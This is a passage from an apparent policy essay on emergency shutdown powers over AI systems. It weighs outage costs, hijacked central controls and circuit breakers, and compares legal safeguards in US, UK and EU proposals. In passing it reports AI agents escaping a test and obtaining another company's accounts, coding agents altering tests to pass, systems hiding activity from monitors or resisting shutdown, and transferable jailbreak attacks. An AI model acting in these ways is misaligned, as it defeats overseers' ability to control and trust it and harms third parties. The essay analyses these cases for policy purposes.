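| AWS, 2025 | Reliance of other services on one database | A backlog of expired leases | 14.5 hours |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | A file copied to the whole network | Engineers suspected an attack | 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 for everything |
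| Microsoft, 2026 | Automatic transfer of traffic | Devices kept reconnecting | Nearly 24 hours |

Haranas reports that Microsoft's outage affected police departments, schools, OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials who planned to email a shutdown order might have been unable to reach the developer that day.

### Turning a control against its owner

Intruders have hijacked central controls that governments wanted for their own use. *The Athens Affair* (2007), by the computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, describes the best-documented case. From about August 2004 to March 2005, somebody tapped more than 100 mobile phones in Greece, including those of the prime minister and several other ministers.

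The intruders at Vodafone Greece used functions that the equipment maker Ericsson had built into telephone exchanges for lawful wiretaps. An upgrade had installed these functions even though Vodafone hadn't bought the separate software that would have managed wiretaps and kept a record of them. The company therefore had a powerful control that it didn't use or monitor. In January 2005, a fault in the intruders' own software stopped some text messages from arriving, which led Ericsson to discover the software in March. Vodafone then removed it before the police could trace whoever was listening.

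Microsoft gave the name Salt Typhoon to a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government. In November 2024 US agencies confirmed that hackers linked to that government had broken into several American telecoms companies. They stole call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. It isn't clear from the public evidence that the hackers got in through the companies' wiretap systems, so the case mainly shows that these systems are a valuable target for hackers who are already inside a network.

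In both cases the companies held the controls for a legitimate purpose. Strict rules about who may order a wiretap did not stop people who used the controls without permission. A law that restricted AI shutdown orders to real emergencies would not stop such people either.

### Does the case against back doors apply to a stop command?

In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson, Steven Bellovin and twelve other security researchers argued against laws that would guarantee police access to encrypted messages. They made three main objections. Such access would force companies to abandon good practices, such as deleting each encryption key after use. It would make systems more complex, and so more likely to contain flaws. It would also create a store of keys or credentials that attackers would try very hard to steal. They added that if one country demanded access, others would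 too.

The objection about deleting keys doesn't apply to a command that only stops a system, because carrying it out doesn't require reading or storing messages. Misuse would also be much easier to notice. The Greek wiretaps went undetected for months, whereas a hospital would notice within minutes that its AI model had stopped. Someone who stole a stop credential could probably use it only once before the company replaced it.

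But an attacker might need to use a stolen credential only once. A hostile state might save it for the first hour of a war, and a criminal might demand money not to use it. The objections about complexity and stolen credentials therefore still apply, as Nvidia argued about kill switches in chips. An intruder could also disable the control so that it failed in a real emergency. *Keys Under Doormats* is a weaker argument against a stop command than against access to messages, but it gives good reasons to keep the command simple, because a control that can only stop a model is safer than one that can also change the model or install software.

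The full argument does apply to the monitoring that a developer uses to decide when to stop. A system that searches customers' conversations for signs of danger needs access to them, and anyone who broke into the system could read them.

### When a stop rule makes things worse

Even a stop that works as designed can backfire. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a large fall to give people time to think. China introduced one in January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall ended trading for the day.

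The rule closed the market on its first day, 4 January. On 7 January the index fell by 5 per cent within 15 minutes of opening, and the loss reached 7 per cent within about two minutes of trading restarting. Regulators withdrew the rule that evening. Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt sell quickly to avoid being trapped, and so cause the halt. Traders had other reasons to sell that week. China's currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

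The American breakers pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent, pause it again at 13 per cent, and end trading for the day at 20 per cent. They halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. Each time, trading resumed and the index did not reach the second threshold. An industry working group later concluded that the breakers had worked as intended and found no sign of a magnet effect.

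The gap between thresholds probably explains part of the difference. After the first halt, a further fall of 2.1 per cent was enough to close the Chinese market for the day, while the American market had to fall a further 6.5 per cent to trigger even a second pause. The comparison is imperfect because the two markets differ in many ways and the Federal Reserve was also supporting the American economy.

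People could rush to act before an AI stop takes effect. If customers expected a popular model to go offline at a published threshold, they might overload it by hurrying to finish their work. A developer that expected a ban on large training runs might start one early. These risks are a reason to leave wide gaps between warning levels and to avoid announcing a stop long in advance.

### The cost of stopping what people rely on

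A shutdown does more harm as people come to depend on the system. Suppose a hospital writes 600 prescriptions a day. When it first adopts an AI model to check them, its pharmacists can still check all 600, so losing the model does little harm. A few years later, it employs only enough pharmacists to check 150, and each day without the model leaves 450 unchecked. An 18-day shutdown like the one in June would leave 8,100 unchecked.

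The remaining staff may also have lost some of their skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors in Poland who look for growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found such growths 28.4 per cent of the time before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 per cent of the time afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop, but it suggests that a hospital can't simply go back to how it worked before if it loses its AI.

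Ransomware attacks, which lock an organisation's computers until it pays, give an idea of how much harm suddenly losing an AI model could do. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay found that American hospitals treated 17 to 25 per cent fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Patients already in hospital when the attack began were more likely to die. Losing one AI model would usually do less harm than losing most of a hospital's computers, so these figures are closer to a worst case.

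In finance, one site can serve many institutions. Haranas reports that a power fault at a Google data centre in London in October 2026 disrupted services for about six hours, affecting HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut, as well as courts and hospitals. A data-centre shutdown could interrupt the systems that calculate a firm's risks, according to A-Team Insight. A bank that lost these systems would have to stop trading or trade without knowing its exposure.

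Shutting down many data centres at once could also destabilise the power grid, because supply and demand must match at every moment. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power, suddenly removing 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Operators had to cut generation quickly to keep the system stable. An order to close every AI data centre in a region could remove even more demand at once. Restarting is risky too. In 2021, Facebook worried that a sudden jump in power use of tens of megawatts at one site could damage its electrical systems.

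Some people don't know they depend on a service until it fails. Okunytė (2026) reports in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* that fifteen guests at a German theme park hotel suffered chlorine injuries in November 2026 after a Microsoft outage blocked the warnings.

Growing dependence on AI also makes a shutdown switch less useful in an emergency. Suppose shutting down an AI system would prevent a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. If the shutdown costs $100 million, it is worth ordering when the chance of disaster is above 0.1 per cent. If dependence raises the cost to $5 billion, the chance must be above 5 per cent, so whoever controls the switch should wait for much stronger evidence while the danger grows.

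### Keeping essential work going

Switching to an older version of a system can limit the damage from a failure but cause other errors. During Cloudflare's 2025 outage, customers on an older version of its software saw no error pages. Engineers moved two other services to that version, which reduced the damage before anyone had found the cause. But the older software rated every visitor as a probable robot, so some websites turned away real people. An older AI model may keep a hospital running but miss dangerous prescriptions that the new one would catch, and the hospital should check for this before it has to switch.

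Moving to another developer is harder. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) cites a warning from the monitoring company ThousandEyes that AI services can't add capacity as quickly as ordinary websites because the chips they need are specialised and scarce. If two equally large developers each use 70 per cent of their capacity and one has to stop, the other faces demand equal to 140 per cent of its capacity. A hospital would need to reserve capacity in advance or keep a model on its own chips.

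A customer whose AI service is suspended may have to pay for its own backup. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which exclude liability for losses when the company suspends a service. Backups can also cause problems, as in November 2026, when a fault in the disaster-recovery system of Workday, which makes payroll software, disrupted its live service (Frank (2026), in *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites*).

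Operators can throttle a system in stages, by slowing it down or stopping its least important work first. AWS did this during its recovery, delaying background jobs to let urgent requests through. Similarly, when two large generators on Britain's power grid failed within moments of each other on 9 August 2019, automatic equipment cut off about 5 per cent of demand, which saved the rest of the grid. About a million customers lost power but had it back within an hour. However, some trains shut themselves down and needed a technician to restart them, which delayed passengers for many hours.

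Another way to stage a stop is to refuse new work but let current work finish safely. On 13 November 2026, 17 of the 22 American centres that control aircraft between airports became unstable (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). Officials kept planes from taking off, which left controllers with fewer aircraft to handle. Even so, the stop, which lasted about five hours, disrupted more than 18,000 flights over three days, according to *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026). It would be equally sensible to let a hospital's AI finish the prescriptions it has started, but a rogue agent must not be allowed to finish its work.

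After its 2025 outage, Cloudflare decided to add "more global kill switches for features". With a switch for the faulty feature, engineers could have turned it off once they knew the cause and kept most traffic moving. Central switches can therefore reduce the harm from central failures if each one stops only a small part of the system. A-Team Insight points out that to isolate one AI system, operators need to know in advance where it runs and what else depends on it. Otherwise, they may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system on and shutting down a whole site.

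Facebook had long run "storm" drills, in which it deliberately took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It had never practised losing its entire network, but it credits the drills with helping staff restart everything without another major failure. AWS had no established procedure for clearing its backlog of leases, which took about three hours. The two companies had different faults, so we can't tell from their accounts how much time drills save, but the accounts are a reason to test restarting a system as well as stopping it.

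### Shared code and shared suppliers

Spreading control among many people doesn't prevent them from failing together, which gives supporters of a central switch a strong reply to all these cases. The computers that crashed in July 2024 belonged to thousands of separate organisations but failed together because they all ran CrowdStrike's software. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in an encryption library that anyone could inspect and run. It exposed about 17 per cent of the world's secure web servers, and no central operator could fix them all.

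Downloaded AI models have the same weakness, because every copy of an open-weight model has the same flaws. Different models can share flaws too. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues developed text that got past the safeguards of open models and found that it often worked on closed ones.

Central operators can also repair some failures faster. Cloudflare fixed most of its network in about three hours by sending out one good file, while CrowdStrike's customers needed days because so many computers had to be fixed individually. If a dangerous flaw appeared in an open-weight model, its developer could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone install it.

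This reply shows that decentralised ownership isn't enough, but it doesn't show that central control is safer. The computers running CrowdStrike's software failed together because the company could update them all at once. As part of its remedy, the company let customers decide when and where to install updates. Organisations that update at different times are less likely to fail together, but those that wait are exposed to new attacks for longer.

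Using several suppliers helps if their systems are separate. An expert at the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) recommended running services on more than one cloud to reduce the risk of outages like the one at AWS. A hospital that bought its main and backup models from different developers could still lose both if they ran in the same data centre. A backup that used different software on different machines would be safer, even if it was less capable.

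## Can law hold the switch-holder to emergencies?

A backup helps a hospital whether a fault, an intruder or an official shuts down its AI system. The law is another safeguard against the official. American and British legislators have proposed powers to stop AI systems, and the European Union has enacted one, all with conditions attached. The closest thing to an established standard for judging those conditions comes from internet shutdowns.

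### The tests for an internet shutdown

More than 170 countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which lets governments restrict speech only by law and only where necessary for purposes such as national security. In 2022 the UN human rights office set out what this means for internet shutdowns:

- Legality: a clear, public law authorises the order.
- Necessity: the order serves a legitimate aim that milder measures would not achieve.
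- Proportionality: it affects as few people and services as possible.
- Publication: officials announce the order, its legal basis and its scope.
- Time limit: it lasts no longer than the need for it.
- Independent review: a court or similar body approves it beforehand, and people can seek redress afterwards.

The European Court of Human Rights applied similar tests in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012). A Turkish court had ordered a block on one website accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the country's founder. The telecoms authority said it could do this only by blocking all of Google Sites, the service that hosted the page. As a result, Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student, lost access to his own site, which was unrelated. The European court ruled against Turkey, partly because the Turkish judges had not considered a narrower measure. A hospital that loses its AI model because another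 customer's agent has gone wrong is in much the same position as Yıldırım.

Courts can decide more easily whether an official had the power to order a shutdown than whether the shutdown was necessary. When Zimbabwe's government cut off the internet during protests in January 2019, the High Court ruled within a week that the minister who gave the order had no legal power to do so. The judge didn't have to decide how dangerous the protests were. A judge who must decide whether a shutdown was necessary needs evidence that the government may hold and want to keep secret. In the Kashmir case, India's Supreme Court required shutdowns to be proportionate but left the government to review its own orders.

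While these rules protect speech, an order against one dangerous model can be closer to a product recall. Requiring a court hearing before anyone stops an agent that is attacking hospitals would be unreasonable. But the tests are still useful for AI, because applying them requires looking at how an order affects people who have done nothing wrong.

### What H.R. 9917 would allow

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It would apply only to companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. But the Secretary would have to update the definitions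 of covered systems and companies every year, so a later administration might extend the power to smaller companies without going back to Congress.

A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The Secretary could order any of these after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto the order. The order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident.

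A covered incident is one in which the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides what it is doing from a monitor, does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario").

Only incidents involving deaths or damage have to reach a minimum level of harm. A coding agent that cheats on a task by altering the tests, or ignores a restriction to finish sooner, is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Developers see such behaviour fairly often, so a Secretary who wanted to act against a company could probably find a covered incident in its logs. The incident doesn't have to be ongoing, either. The main protection left is proportionality, since it would be hard to justify shutting down a whole model over one cheating agent.

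A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A model could therefore be off for a week before the company knows the result. The hospital that leaves 450 prescriptions a day unchecked without its model would leave 3,150 unchecked in that time.

The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. Judges could suspend the order while they consider the case, but they are often reluctant to do so when the government cites national security. The hospital can't use this procedure, because the bill offers it only to the company that received the order.

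The order has no end date. Even the cyber-emergency bill of 2010 would have limited its orders to 30 days at a time.

The bill's publication requirements are also weak. The company must, as far as practicable, tell users about the order and how it may affect them. The Secretary must send Congress a report on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to publish the report. Confidential information that the company submits is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

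Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That would ruin the smallest covered company, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day and might prefer to pay. A lawsuit by the Attorney General is a stronger threat to a large company, because executives who defy a judge's order can be held in contempt of court.

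The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will be in a better position because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the House.

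### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which its supporters often cite. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses.) Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

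The unreleased model is probably the smaller obstacle. The bill defines a covered system by the cost of its computing alone. The customer and revenue conditions apply to the company, so OpenAI could meet them with its public models. But a court might read the bill more narrowly, because the revenue has to come from "such technology".

The exclusion for testing is harder to get around. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached another company's servers. OpenAI could reply that the bill doesn't require "other structured testing" to take place in a controlled environment, and that the agents were still trying to complete the evaluation. Both readings are reasonable, and that ambiguity is a flaw in an emergency law.

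If the government's reading were accepted, the breach would count as a loss of control even if it had caused less than $100 million of damage. An order would have added little by then, since OpenAI was already stopping the test runs.

The duty to report incidents within 15 days might have done more good. If OpenAI had reported the warning signs its staff saw in late May, outsiders could have started asking questions by mid-June, almost a month before the agents obtained Hugging Face accounts. But the 15 days start only when a company "becomes aware" of a covered incident, and OpenAI's leaders had not understood what their staff had seen. Congress could improve the bill by excluding only tests that stay inside the test environment, and by starting the 15 days when any employee sees a system leave it.

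### Sobel's amendment and what replaced it

Sobel's proposal requires more serious harm than the American bill but lets officials act before it happens. Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important computer system, and that this posed a "catastrophic risk". That means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life, so one agent cheating on a coding task would not qualify.

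The minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons within seven days, and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. This is the best publication rule in any of the proposals. Data-centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. They could reopen only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another. But the amendment sets no limit on how long a shutdown can last, and a debate would not end one.

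The High Court could cancel or change the minister's requirements and order compensation, but the amendment provides for this only when the minister uses the powers meant for an operator suspected of disobeying, such as closing its premises. An operator that obeyed the original direction would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, where compensation is much harder to get. Sobel surely didn't mean to treat obedient companies worse, and a small change in wording would fix this.

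The House of Commons never voted on the idea. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs debated the amendment alongside many others on 16 June. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), they voted on three of the others, rejected all three and passed the bill.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, brought the proposal back in the House of Lords. His version, in UK Parliament's *RUNNING LIST OF ALL AMENDMENTS IN GRAND COMMITTEE* (2026), also covers companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale and allows prison terms of up to two years for anyone who fails to prepare for a shutdown. It also shows how easily safeguards can be lost through drafting errors. The new section on prison terms changed the numbering, so the duty to give notice and explain the right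 to go to court now refers to the sentencing rules instead of the shutdown powers.

Ministers were meanwhile looking for an alternative. On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. The Cabinet Office rejected a switch that month, and on 19 October the government tabled its own clause.

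In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run tests themselves. Companies that refused could face sanctions. The clause could cover a developer because a British energy company or data centre uses its model. The power is mainly investigative, so it could help find a danger early but would do less than Sobel's amendment during an attack.

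Smith opposes the clause and complains that Parliament would probably have only one day to examine it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government will consult industry and set the details through secondary legislation, which Parliament can usually accept or reject but not amend. The safeguards may therefore depend on rules that ministers have yet to write.

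### The EU's stop button and power of withdrawal

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two different kinds of stop. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that helps to hire staff or diagnose patients, be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". This is edge control, because a hospital, for example, holds the button and uses it only on its own system. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

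Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, the maximum is $900 million, which equals 45 days of the highest American daily penalty.

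The act sets loose grounds for withdrawing a model. The Commission can request withdrawal wherever this is "necessary and appropriate". To ask a developer to reduce a risk that could affect the whole EU, the Commission first needs an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the act doesn't repeat that condition for withdrawal. EU law requires proportionality in any case, so a court would probably expect similar evidence.

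The procedure is better. The Commission must give exact reasons, and the developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before a decision. In urgent cases the Commission can decide first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible. The developer can also ask the EU's courts to annul the decision and to suspend it in the meantime. These steps make Article 93 more suitable for a dangerous product than for an attack in progress.

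China's rules are easier to use than any of these. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. The power isn't limited to emergencies, because violations include generating forbidden political content. Chinese courts are also not independent of the ruling party.

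### The proposals against the tests

| Test | US: H.R. 9917 | UK: NC12 | EU: Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Public grounds, but "loss of control" is very broad | Public grounds, with details left to regulations | Public grounds, but loose ones |
| Necessity | An incident has occurred, even if it is over | A catastrophe is reasonably likely | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Proportionality | Required | Left to general law | Left to general law |
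| Publication | Notice to users; report to Congress, no deadline | Report to Parliament with reasons within 7 days | Reasons given to the developer |
| Time limit | None | None | None |
| Court approval beforehand | None | None | None |
| Court review afterwards | D.C. Circuit, for the company only | High Court, mainly for operators suspected of disobeying | EU courts |

The missing time limits are the most serious failure because they are the easiest to avoid. Britain has a good model in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations. These lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case. The act might be broad enough to cover an AI emergency, though nobody has tested that.

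The lack of prior court approval is easier to defend. If an attack caused losses of $10 million a minute, the rate at which Knight Capital lost money in 2012, it would do $1.2 billion in damage during a two-hour hearing.

### Would the limits hold under pressure?

A law can let officials act immediately in an emergency and require them to seek a judge's approval soon afterward. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires a court order before the government can wiretap a suspected foreign agent. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve the wiretap immediately but must apply to the court within seven days, and the wiretap must stop if the judge refuses. California's law on cutting off mobile service has a similar exception, with a deadline measured in hours.

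The same arrangement would suit AI. The Secretary could order a stop at once but would have to file the evidence within 24 hours and lift the order if a judge didn't confirm it within a week. Critics of the surveillance court note that it usually hears only from the government and approves nearly every application. An AI company would know about the order and could contest it, so the judge would hear both sides.

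Without such a deadline, review can easily come too late. Togo cut off the internet during protests in September 2017, and the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS didn't rule the shutdown unlawful until June 2020. The D.C. Circuit took about seven months to decide TikTok's challenge to the law that threatened to ban it. The delay did little harm only because Congress had given TikTok's owner 270 days to sell the app before the ban took effect, whereas an order under H.R. 9917 would take effect at once.

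In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that the army needed the steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him in less than two months, and he gave the mills back. The case gives some reason for optimism, but the main issue was whether he had any legal authority for the seizure, and the justices didn't have to judge how much steel the army needed. If Congress passes H.R. 9917, a Secretary will have legal authority to act, and the argument will be about whether the incident was serious enough, a question on which judges are much more likely to trust the government.

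Officials who find one law too strict may also use another. H.R. 9917 would probably not have allowed the export-control order of June 2026, because the government feared what people might do with Fable 5 and no covered incident had occurred. But the bill would not stop officials from using export controls again. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators are negotiating a separate bill, which could give officials another way to block models.

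A clearer example is the power the British government proposed in August to ban technology suppliers from critical sectors on national security grounds. A minister could order organisations in sectors such as energy and health to stop using a supplier's products (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). The public notice would have to name the organisation receiving the order but not the supplier, and the minister would have no duty to send the supplier a copy.

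A minister could use this power to cut an AI model off from many hospitals without ordering its developer to shut it down. The minister would not have to meet a catastrophic-risk test or report to Parliament within seven days, and the developer might not know what to challenge. Secrecy has a purpose if a hostile state controls the supplier and could retaliate before hospitals have replaced its products, but it is harder to justify for a company that could fix the fault.

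Congress could make H.R. 9917 the only law under which officials may order the emergency shutdown of an AI model. The 1978 surveillance act has a similar clause, but it did not stop President George W. Bush from authorising wiretaps without the surveillance court's approval after the attacks of September 2001. His lawyers argued that the constitution and a later act of Congress allowed the wiretaps. Once newspapers revealed the programme in 2005, however, the clause gave opponents a clear rule to cite, and the administration put the programme under the court's supervision in 2007.

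### The clauses that matter most

The most important safeguard is an automatic expiry date for shutdown orders. Under H.R. 9917 as introduced, a company has to persuade somebody to lift an order, and the model stays off in the meantime. With an expiry date, the government would have to justify a longer shutdown, and an official who had lost interest or run out of evidence couldn't keep the model off by doing nothing. A judge could also enforce the date without seeing secret information.

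A judge, rather than the official who ordered an AI shutdown, should approve each extension. US presidents have kept renewing the national emergency over Iran that Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979, and Indian officials can follow one 15-day internet shutdown with another. Seven days would be a reasonable limit for the first order. OpenAI needed 11 days to fix its containment in September, so an order for a similar problem would have needed one renewal.

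The definition of an emergency comes next, because it determines how often officials can use the power. H.R. 9917 would be much safer if loss of control and concealment counted as emergencies only when they had caused serious harm or were likely to cause it soon. Sobel's catastrophic-risk test shows that a law can allow action before a disaster without covering every misbehaving agent. As long as companies must report lesser incidents and can stop their own systems without an order, a narrower definition shouldn't delay a necessary stop, though some supporters will worry that it would.

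A clause making the law the only route to a shutdown is almost as important, since limits on one power achieve little if officials can use another. It is also the hardest clause to write, because export controls and product-safety laws have legitimate uses against AI. Congress could leave those laws in place but apply the same expiry date and court review to any order that takes a widely used model offline.

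Customers should also be able to go to court. A developer that needs the government's goodwill may settle, as Anthropic did in June, even if the order was unlawful. A hospital has less to lose by suing and can tell the judge directly what the shutdown is doing to its patients.
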